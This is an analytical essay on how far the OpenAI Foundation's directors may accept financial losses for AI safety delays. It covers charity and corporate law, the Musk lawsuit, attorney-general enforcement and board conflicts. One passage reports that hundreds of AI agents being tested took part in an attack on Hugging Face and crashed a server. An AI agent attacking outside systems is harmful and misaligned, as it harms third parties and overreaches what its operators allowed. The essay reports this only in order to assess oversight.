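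The 2025 amendments also set out ways to protect transactions that benefit a controlling shareholder, such as approval by a committee of disinterested directors. These rules cover acts that give the controlling shareholder "a financial or other benefit" that other shareholders don't share. An investor could argue that progress on the Foundation's mission is such a benefit. This argument seems weak, since the company has the same mission. If a court accepted it, the company would need that kind of approval or have to show that the delay was fair to the other shareholders.

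### Whether a public offering would change the duties

Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June 2026 for a stock offering but hadn't decided when to sell shares. A listing wouldn't by itself change the mission-only rule, the balancing rule or the Foundation's duties as controlling shareholder. The company's charter contains the mission and the mission-only rule in the same article, which the company can't amend without the Foundation's written approval.

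New investors might press the Foundation to agree to changes. According to Fried and Reiter, a large enough majority of stockholders at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic can remove the people appointed to protect its mission. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power. The committee's approval right may be more vulnerable than the charter rule, because it depends on a contract that only OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can read. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive an offering.

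A listing would make it easier to sue over the balancing rule. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can now bring such a case. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion in shares. After a listing, $2 million in shares would be enough. Far more investors could then argue that a delay had nothing to do with safety and that the board had failed to weigh their interests.

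If the committee privately decided to halt an important model, securities law would also bar the Foundation from selling shares before the public found out, because it would be trading on inside information. To reduce its losses from future delays, the board would have to diversify before it knew which model the committee would stop.

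## How much value the directors may give up, and on what record

A safety delay could cost the OpenAI Foundation money that it would otherwise give away. If the Safety and Security Committee held back a model for six months and the company lost 5 percent of its value, the Foundation's ordinary shares would lose about $7.0 billion of the $140.2 billion they were worth at the end of 2025. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, so all shareholders together would lose about $27 billion.

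A loss of that size is plausible. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year, postponing all the company's profits by six months lowers its value by about 4.7 percent. Holding back one model would normally postpone only some of the profits, but the company may permanently lose customers to a competitor. The Foundation's warrant would lose value too, probably by more than 5 percent.

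### The argument from lost grants

A director who opposes the delay can argue that it takes money from other good work. The OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to two programs, one on curing diseases and one on helping society benefit from AI while limiting its risks. A loss of $7.0 billion is more than a quarter of that. On this argument, the board would give up medical research and AI safety grants to prevent an accident that might never happen. The strict view's case for keeping investment and grantmaking separate is unusually strong here, because some of the lost grants would have served the same cause as the delay.

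But the loss wouldn't force the Foundation to cancel grants soon. It would still own $133 billion in shares, more than five times its commitment. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which Not For Private Gain puts at less than 1 percent of its wealth. It made its first full-time hires that month and still had no chief executive in September, so for now it probably lacks staff more than money. The lost $7.0 billion would mostly have paid for grants many years away. Those grants still matter, but a board may reasonably care more about a danger it expects this year.

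The Foundation's certificate of incorporation also bears on the argument. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to take legal action against OpenAI, quotes the original 2015 certificate. It said the charity's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence," so a director could have argued that supplying money was the purpose. The 2020 version, quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), doesn't mention funding. The purpose is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, rather than to advance anyone's private gain.

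Under the current clause, grants and control over what OpenAI releases are both means to the purpose. UPMIFA treats money as a means in much the same way. A charity holds an institutional fund "exclusively for charitable purposes," and its need to make distributions is only part of one of the eight factors that NCCUSL tells boards to consider.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to "advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." Not for Private Gain quotes the case to argue against giving up control of OpenAI, but a critic of an expensive delay could cite the duty to protect assets. That duty can't mean never letting the assets shrink, or a charity could never make a grant. It makes more sense to read it as a duty to protect the assets for the sake of the goals.

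Critics could also point out that the purpose clause doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), worries that this omission will make it hard to hold either of OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. A board that wants to act can still fairly connect a delay to the clause, since an AI system that helps someone start an epidemic doesn't benefit all of humanity. Ebrahim's worry is more serious when a board doesn't want to act, because the clause leaves it room to decide that some other route to the mission is better.

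The company's own directors probably can't weigh lost grants when deciding on a delay, because of the mission-only rule on safety issues. If they could treat lost grants as harm to the mission, every fall in the share price would count against a delay, and the rule would do very little. The Foundation's directors have no such restriction and may weigh the grants.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that without enough capital for computing power and talent, OpenAI would fall behind richer companies with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI. If so, a delay might also let a more reckless developer take the lead. Not for Private Gain replies that competitive advantage helps the mission only indirectly, and only if humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of its rivals. The directors should take this objection more seriously than the one about grants,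 because it concerns the Foundation's purpose itself. But they would need evidence about actual competitors, since almost any company can claim that its rivals are worse.

### Judging a 5 percent loss

Suppose experts advise the board that the model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a disaster that would cost the world $2 trillion, and that six months of testing would halve that chance. The expected benefit of the delay is half a percent of $2 trillion, or $10 billion.

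On the strict view in its modern form, the board may give up $7.0 billion if the Foundation could properly spend that much on the same cause. It probably could, since it already has a grant program for reducing the risks of AI. The board would then have to ask whether $7.0 billion in grants could do more good than the delay. Perhaps they could over many years, but no grant would stop this model from going on sale. The delay therefore meets the strict test, though not by a wide margin.

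The delay would fail under the strict view if the board had to count the $27 billion that all shareholders would lose. But the strict view concerns only what the charity gives up, and company law deals with the $20 billion that other investors would lose. The directors may also subtract what the delay saves. If the disaster would halve the value of OpenAI's shares, reducing its probability by half a percentage point is worth about $350 million to the Foundation.

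If directors may weigh purpose against return, a prudent board could approve the delay without assigning a dollar value to disaster. It would have to consider the loss alongside the Foundation's needs and the shares' connection to its purpose. That connection is close because the company builds the technology named in the purpose clause. Relative to the size of the fund, a 5 percent loss is nearly twice what the clinic loan would cost the health charity over ten years. But the Foundation spends a much smaller share of its wealth than most charities do, so it can afford the loss more easily.

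On the third view, a halt is part of the Foundation's charitable program, and only the general duties apply. The directors should know that the delay may cost $7.0 billion, but they don't have to show that the delay is a good investment. So on these facts the delay is lawful under all three views, which differ mainly in how much the directors have to prove.

### A 50 percent loss or a speculative gain

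If the delay halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $70 billion and all shareholders together about $270 billion. The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold from its level at the restructuring. If the price fell to half that level, it would have to rise more than twentyfold before the warrant paid anything, so the warrant might become nearly worthless.

On the strict view, testing would have to lower the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by at least 3.5 percentage points, up from 0.35 points for the smaller loss. The board in the example expects to lower it by only half a point, so the delay would not meet that standard. It might if the model could plausibly help someone kill millions of people, because the harm would then far exceed $2 trillion.

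A board that weighs purpose against return would still have about $70 billion in shares, nearly three times what the Foundation has committed to grants. It could still pay its bills, so the loss wouldn't automatically be imprudent. But the duty to preserve capital would count heavily, and the board would need strong evidence of danger and a good explanation of why nothing cheaper would work.

The size of the loss would matter even if the halt were purely a program decision. A company worth half as much might be unable to raise money for computing power, and its researchers might leave. The Foundation could then control safety at a company that no longer built important models. No statute or case says what percentage loss is too large, but a loss that threatens the Foundation's ability to carry out its purpose is much harder to defend than one that only makes it poorer.

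The case for delay is weaker when the safety gain is speculative, whatever the delay costs. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 and testing would halve it, the expected benefit would be only $100 million, against a loss of $7.0 billion. The strict view would rule out the delay, and a board that weighed purpose against return would struggle to call it reasonable. If the delay were a program decision, a court might still defer to the directors, provided they had studied the danger and weren't acting on vague unease.

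Often nobody will be able to estimate the chance at all. The directors can then start with a short delay to learn more. If the cost is proportional to time, two weeks of testing would cost the Foundation about $540 million instead of $7.0 billion. After those two weeks, the board would have better reasons for either releasing the model or extending the delay.

### The business judgment rule and the rule against hindsight

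Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation, and a challenger has to prove otherwise. The presumption fails if the directors had a personal stake in the outcome or were grossly careless about informing themselves, and the court then examines the decision much more closely.

Charity directors get similar treatment. NCCUSL describes UPMIFA's standard of prudence as consistent with the business judgment rule "as applied to charitable institutions." According to its comments, courts have tended to hold nonprofit directors to a standard close to the corporate one since a 1974 federal decision, *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School*. The charity's purpose still matters, so accepting a $7.0 billion loss to protect strangers could be good judgment for the Foundation's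 board.

The rule doesn't protect every decision honest directors make. Not for Private Gain cites authority that a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose or assets doesn't bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approved it. A safety delay is unlikely to threaten the purpose, but someone challenging a 50 percent loss would certainly argue that it threatens the assets.

UPMIFA also has a rule against hindsight, which in Delaware's version requires a court to judge compliance by the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision. Suppose the committee halts a model in June, and by December the tests have found nothing wrong. The delay now looks like a waste of $7.0 billion, but a court would have to consider what the directors knew in June. The same rule would protect a board that released a model after careful testing and later learned that criminals had used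 it to shut down a hospital.

The rule protects each decision based only on the information available when the directors made it. If tests cleared the model in August, the directors couldn't use what they believed in June to justify waiting until December. So they should review a long delay regularly.

Delaware also kept the rule on special skills that Kansas removed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. If the Act applied to a halt, a court would probably expect him to notice a flaw in a test that a director without his expertise might miss.

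### What a good record contains

The directors should write down their reasons before they halt the model, beginning with a specific danger and the evidence for it. For example, they could write that the model broke into a simulated hospital network in 12 of 50 trials, and that the company's safeguards stopped it in only 5 of those 12. Writing only that "the model may be unsafe" would be too vague. They should also state which test results would end the delay.

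Next, the board should compare the delay with cheaper alternatives. The company might release the model only to customers it has checked, remove the model's ability to run code, or wait two weeks instead of six months. Not for Private Gain, a 2025 letter to the attorneys general about the restructuring, included in its first question for OpenAI what analyses the board had done and what alternatives it had considered. An attorney general would probably ask the same about a costly delay.

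The cost estimate can be a range, such as $3 billion to $12 billion, with an explanation of what would raise or lower it. It should cover the grants the Foundation has already promised as well as the value of its shares. The Foundation's board should keep this estimate separate from the company's safety decision. If the company's directors approved a release after reading a memo about the share price, they would appear to have considered the financial interests they must ignore.

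The directors can get expert advice most easily from the company, but many of its employees own shares and may prefer an early release, so at least some of the advice should come from outsiders. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation good access to information. The committee's chair must receive whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus any additional safety information that board gets. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

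Finally, the record should connect the delay to the purpose clause. The directors might explain that a model which lets criminals shut down hospitals would harm people who never chose to use it, and so wouldn't benefit all of humanity. They should also admit what the mission would lose through the delay, including the help that patients or scientists would have received from the model in those six months. If the record listed only the benefits of waiting, the directors would appear not to have weighed them against the losses.

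A detailed record of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals, so the board may not want to publish it. The board could instead describe the contents to California's attorney general. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee already have to be available to meet with that office twice a year.

### The rejection of Elon Musk's bid

In February 2025, when the board still planned to give up control of the business, it turned down a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit on mission grounds. The offer came from a group of investors led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Metz (2025) reported that the board's decision was unanimous and that its chair, Bret Taylor, called the offer an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition.

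OpenAI gave several reasons for rejecting Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid. In a letter quoted by NBC New York, its lawyer William Savitt wrote that the proposal was "not a bid at all" and in any case was not in the best interest of OpenAI's mission. The letter also objected to the bid's numerous conditions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. Another lawyer for the board, Andrew Nussbaum, had said earlier that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

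Nussbaum's statement will be awkward for anyone who later claims that the directors have a duty to protect the value of the stake. If the mission was their only duty when they refused $97.4 billion, it is hard to see why they would lack the power to accept a $7.0 billion loss for its sake. But the statement was a lawyer's public comment during a dispute, and it doesn't bind a court. It also leaves out the directors' duty of care.

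The board's rejection of the offer from Musk's group is weaker evidence that it will knowingly give up value, because the directors doubted that the offer was real and may have thought the nonprofit's interest was worth more. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and warrant were worth about $70 billion more than the group had offered. Under the rule against hindsight, that later gain doesn't show that the directors decided carefully in February.

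It is unclear how carefully the board decided. The offer arrived on a Monday and the board rejected it that Friday. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, complained that Sam Altman and Taylor had already dismissed it in public. Four days may be enough to reject a competitor's conditional offer for a charity that isn't for sale, but it would be very little time to study a delay that might cost $7.0 billion, unless the danger was urgent.

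### Giving up value for the mission or to insiders

When the Foundation loses $7.0 billion because of a safety delay, its directors and business partners don't receive the money. Competitors may win some customers as a by-product. The legal problem is much more serious when insiders profit from a charity's loss. In the 1974 case cited by NCCUSL, trustees of Sibley Hospital in Washington had left large sums in accounts that paid little or no interest, at banks to which some of them had ties. The hospital gave up income without any benefit to its patients.

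The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring concerned this second kind of loss. If the nonprofit received too little of the new company, investors and employees received too much. The mission can't justify such an underpayment unless the charity gets something in return. OpenAI argued that the charity did benefit, because sharing ownership with employees was necessary to attract people who could build safe AI. That can justify paying employees well, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit's share was large enough.

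The two sides disagreed about the 2019 reorganization as well. According to the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's staff, research and computing resources into a business whose profits would go mostly to investors for years. The petitioners wanted the charity's assets fully and fairly valued and transferred to independent nonprofits, as California had demanded when nonprofit health providers became businesses in the 1990s. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had received fair market value in 2019, based on an independent valuation. It also argued that the health cases rested on a statute about health facilities, and that Musk's bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit no longer planned to give up control.

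Because the nonprofit kept control, the valuation no longer had to put a price on it, which had been the hardest part. *Not for Private Gain* had objected that the original plan put no dollar value on control and that no amount of money could replace it. The remaining question was whether 26 percent of the company and a warrant were worth as much as the nonprofit's old financial rights, which were roughly 2 percent of the equity and all profits above the investors' caps.

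Whether the nonprofit did better by trading its old terms for a 26 percent stake and a warrant depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old terms entitled it to 2 percent of the first $1 trillion that the company paid its owners and to everything after that. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms, against $130 billion from the stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old terms, against $2.6 trillion from the stake plus whatever the warrant added. Leaving out the warrant, the old terms are better once the total passes about $1.3 trillion. The Foundation gave up part of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, which is unlikely, in exchange for more money if OpenAI has more ordinary success. It can also start spending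 that money sooner.

Both attorneys general accepted the exchange. Delaware's review covered whether the nonprofit was "treated fairly," according to the State AG Report, and California's attorney general relied on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But the California memorandum contains no valuation, and the attorney general relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers. The price may well have been fair, but outsiders can't confirm that from the memorandum. Not For Private Gain called the final result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the mission.

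A more recent proposal could raise the same problem. OpenAI has suggested that AI companies give the Trump administration 5 percent of their equity. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't clarified whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. At the end-2025 value, issuing new shares would cost the Foundation about $7.0 billion and other shareholders about $20 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would bear the entire cost of about $27 billion. The Foundation's mission might justify giving the government a stake, but it is hard to see how it would justify sparing Microsoft and the other investors their $20 billion share of the cost.

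## Who could challenge the directors

Very few people can take the OpenAI Foundation's directors to court, whether for giving up too much money or for doing too little about safety. The people a charity serves usually can't sue. Suing is even harder for those the Foundation serves, because it exists to benefit all of humanity and hardly anyone can claim a greater interest in its work than anyone else.

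The state attorney general is the main enforcer. In California, nobody else could sue over a breach of charitable trust until 1964, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority for allegedly abandoning the college's purpose. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the attorney general, a trustee, the person who created the trust or anyone else with a special interest in it may now sue.

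A dissenting director of the Foundation could probably sue in California. Suppose Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, believed his colleagues had allowed a dangerous release to protect the share price. He could ask a court to intervene without first persuading the attorney general. His colleagues might not be able to end the case by voting him off the board, because in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) the California Supreme Court let a charity's director continue her lawsuit after she lost her seat. But they could argue that Delaware's rules on who may sue apply, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation.

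Most attorneys general have few full-time staff for this work, often fewer than three, according to the 2016 study that Cornell cites. But OpenAI has received far more attention than most charities do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half before the restructuring. The restructuring agreements also let the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, as Not For Private Gain notes, so a staff shortage matters less here.

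### Why the states are unlikely to object to a delay

If the committee halted a model and the Foundation lost $7.0 billion, an attorney general could accuse the directors of wasting charitable assets. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be suing over a loss that, under their own agreements, the company's directors were not supposed to consider. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also assured the public in 2025 that under those agreements "safety will be prioritized."

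Later attorneys general may have other priorities. In the same statement, Bonta welcomed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California, and the Hershey case showed that an attorney general running for higher office may intervene when voters fear for their jobs. An objection based on layoffs would be weak. An attorney general would have a much better case if a director who voted for the delay owned shares in a competitor, or if the board had given up billions without studying the danger.

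### What they could do about too little safety

The attorneys general have more reason to complain that the directors did too little. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of the AI agents OpenAI was testing took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

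These were the company's decisions. The attorneys general could ask what the Foundation's committee did after hearing about the earlier warnings or, if it didn't hear about them, why not. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three of its commitments: to consider only the mission on safety issues, to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors on the company's board.

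In July, Bracy and Aguilar wrote that the California attorney general's office had responded to their public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. The office later announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements.

An attorney general who found a breach could go to court to enforce the agreements or the directors' general duties. A judge might order the Foundation to hire staff for safety oversight, or might remove directors who had neglected it. A challenge to a particular release would be harder to win, because directors can study a danger carefully and still be wrong. Neglect would be easier to show if, for example, the board had never asked the company for an account of the July attack.

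Such a case might also come too late. In the Hershey dispute, about six weeks passed between the first news of the sale and the court order that blocked it, but OpenAI can announce a model and release it on the same day. An attorney general would probably need a warning from someone inside OpenAI to stop a release.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken two conditions of his gifts: that it remain a nonprofit and that it make its technology open source. He also asked California's attorney general to make him a relator, a private person who sues on the state's behalf.

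In April 2025, the California attorney general's office refused Musk's requests to sue Altman and OpenAI. A deputy wrote that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use," whereas a relator generally has no personal stake, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). In June, the office declined to reconsider.

Musk therefore had to rely on his rights as a donor, which many lawyers considered weak. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to become a business. OpenAI argued that donors have no special interest in a charity. It added that Musk had given through donor-advised funds and another intermediary, so the money was no longer his when it reached OpenAI.

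In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She relied partly on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. When the university failed to appoint someone qualified, the court let the donor sue. Gonzalez Rogers saw no reason to treat Musk differently for using intermediaries, who gave the money to OpenAI on his advice. She reasoned that doing so would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

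Her ruling lets a donor enforce the terms of a gift but doesn't let every donor supervise the charity. A gift can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Someone who gave OpenAI money specifically for safety research might sue if it spent the money on advertising. That donor would have a much weaker basis for challenging the release of a model, and it is hard to imagine gift terms that would let a donor challenge a safety delay. State courts in California and Delaware also needn't follow the ruling, because it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law.

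After three weeks of testimony that spring, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found on May 18 that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. To meet the deadline, he had to show that he neither discovered nor should have discovered the alleged wrong before August 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

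The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, not whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said afterward that the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts." That overstates the verdict.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested he would have trouble winning. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge on facts such as when someone learned of a problem, and the judge reached the same conclusion as the advisory jury. The jury's verdict itself formally carries no weight with a higher court, as a jury researcher points out in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury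 May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Even a successful appeal would not address how much OpenAI's directors may give up for safety, because it would concern the company's turn toward profit.

The deadline is much less of a problem for California's attorney general, who generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

### Lawsuits by the company's shareholders

Delaware law lets shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company sue its directors for failing to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough to sue alone. People who own no shares can't bring this suit, even if the company's conduct harms them.

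Investors who want more profit are the obvious plaintiffs, but others could sue too. After a listing, $2 million in shares would be enough to bring a suit, so a pension fund or a group of safety campaigners could buy that amount and argue that the directors had neglected the public benefit. That argument would be harder to make on safety issues, because the company's charter requires the directors to consider only the mission instead of balancing it against profit. The shareholders could instead accuse the directors of breaking that rule, and the ownership threshold might not apply to such a claim because it covers suits over the balancing duty.

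None of these suits enforces the Foundation's duties as a charity, and neither does a suit against it as controlling shareholder.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano's appointment met the requirement to add a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum.

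Critics believe the overlap favors the share price, because the nine directors are supposed to protect the mission while also trying to raise the company's value, and the pressure on them is mostly to raise its value. Investors, employees and customers will complain quickly about a costly delay. Hardly anyone outside will know if the directors fail to ask about a dangerous test, and few of those who find out can sue. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee consists of part-time directors.

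OpenAI's defenders can reasonably answer that the two roles shouldn't conflict, because the company has the same mission as the Foundation and its directors must put that mission first on safety issues. People who sit on both boards also know more about the company's models than outsiders would. OpenAI called its charitable mission its "North Star" in its 2025 letter to California's attorney general. The attorneys general accepted the overlap, and Kolter testified that nobody resisted when his committee asked for delays.

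This answer works best when everyone agrees that an issue concerns safety. It works less well when the Foundation has to bargain with the company, for example over how many staff the company must provide or whether the committee's approval right covers a training run, because the same nine people are then on both sides. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their two sets of duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The Foundation could easily improve matters by hiring its own lawyer, if it hasn't already, and letting Kolter and Christiano lead its side of any negotiation.

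### Directors with business interests

Most of the financial ties that critics describe are to OpenAI's suppliers, partners and customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Sam Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a fusion energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

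Those five are a majority of the company's nine directors. Not For Private Gain argues that most members of both boards have ties that could affect their judgment when the mission and the company's profits diverge. It acknowledges that Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board has a majority that is independent under a narrow definition.

Some of these interests matter more than others. If a long delay slowed OpenAI's growth, the company might buy less power and fewer chips, which could cost Altman a great deal of money. A six-month delay to the next model would probably have little effect on a bank that uses OpenAI's products.

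Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who have no stake in the outcome. If most of the directors have a conflict, a Delaware court may require them to prove that their decision was fair. Delaware courts recognize that a director who sits on two boards can't be fully loyal to both organizations when the organizations' interests conflict, even though sitting on both boards isn't a financial interest.

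The conflicts should matter more when the directors allow a release than when they delay one. A challenger can argue that Altman's own investments explain a vote to release a model despite warnings, but those investments can hardly explain a vote for a delay that lowers their value. So a court has more reason to defer to directors accused of giving up too much value than to directors accused of neglecting safety. The company's other investors would disagree, since they could accuse the same directors of favoring the Foundation.

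### What the directors could lose personally

No ordinary director could repay a $7.0 billion loss, so a court that found against the directors would be more likely to block their decision or remove them from the board. Musk sought both hundreds of billions of dollars and Altman's removal from the board.

Delaware lets a nonprofit corporation's certificate protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. The company's charter gives its own directors similar protection.

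A Foundation director who approves an expensive delay in good faith, after studying the danger, therefore faces little personal legal risk, even if the model later proves safe. A director who ignores warnings about a model because a delay would hurt a company he or she partly owns faces much more. The certificate wouldn't protect that director from damages, and a court could also order the director to give up any personal profit.
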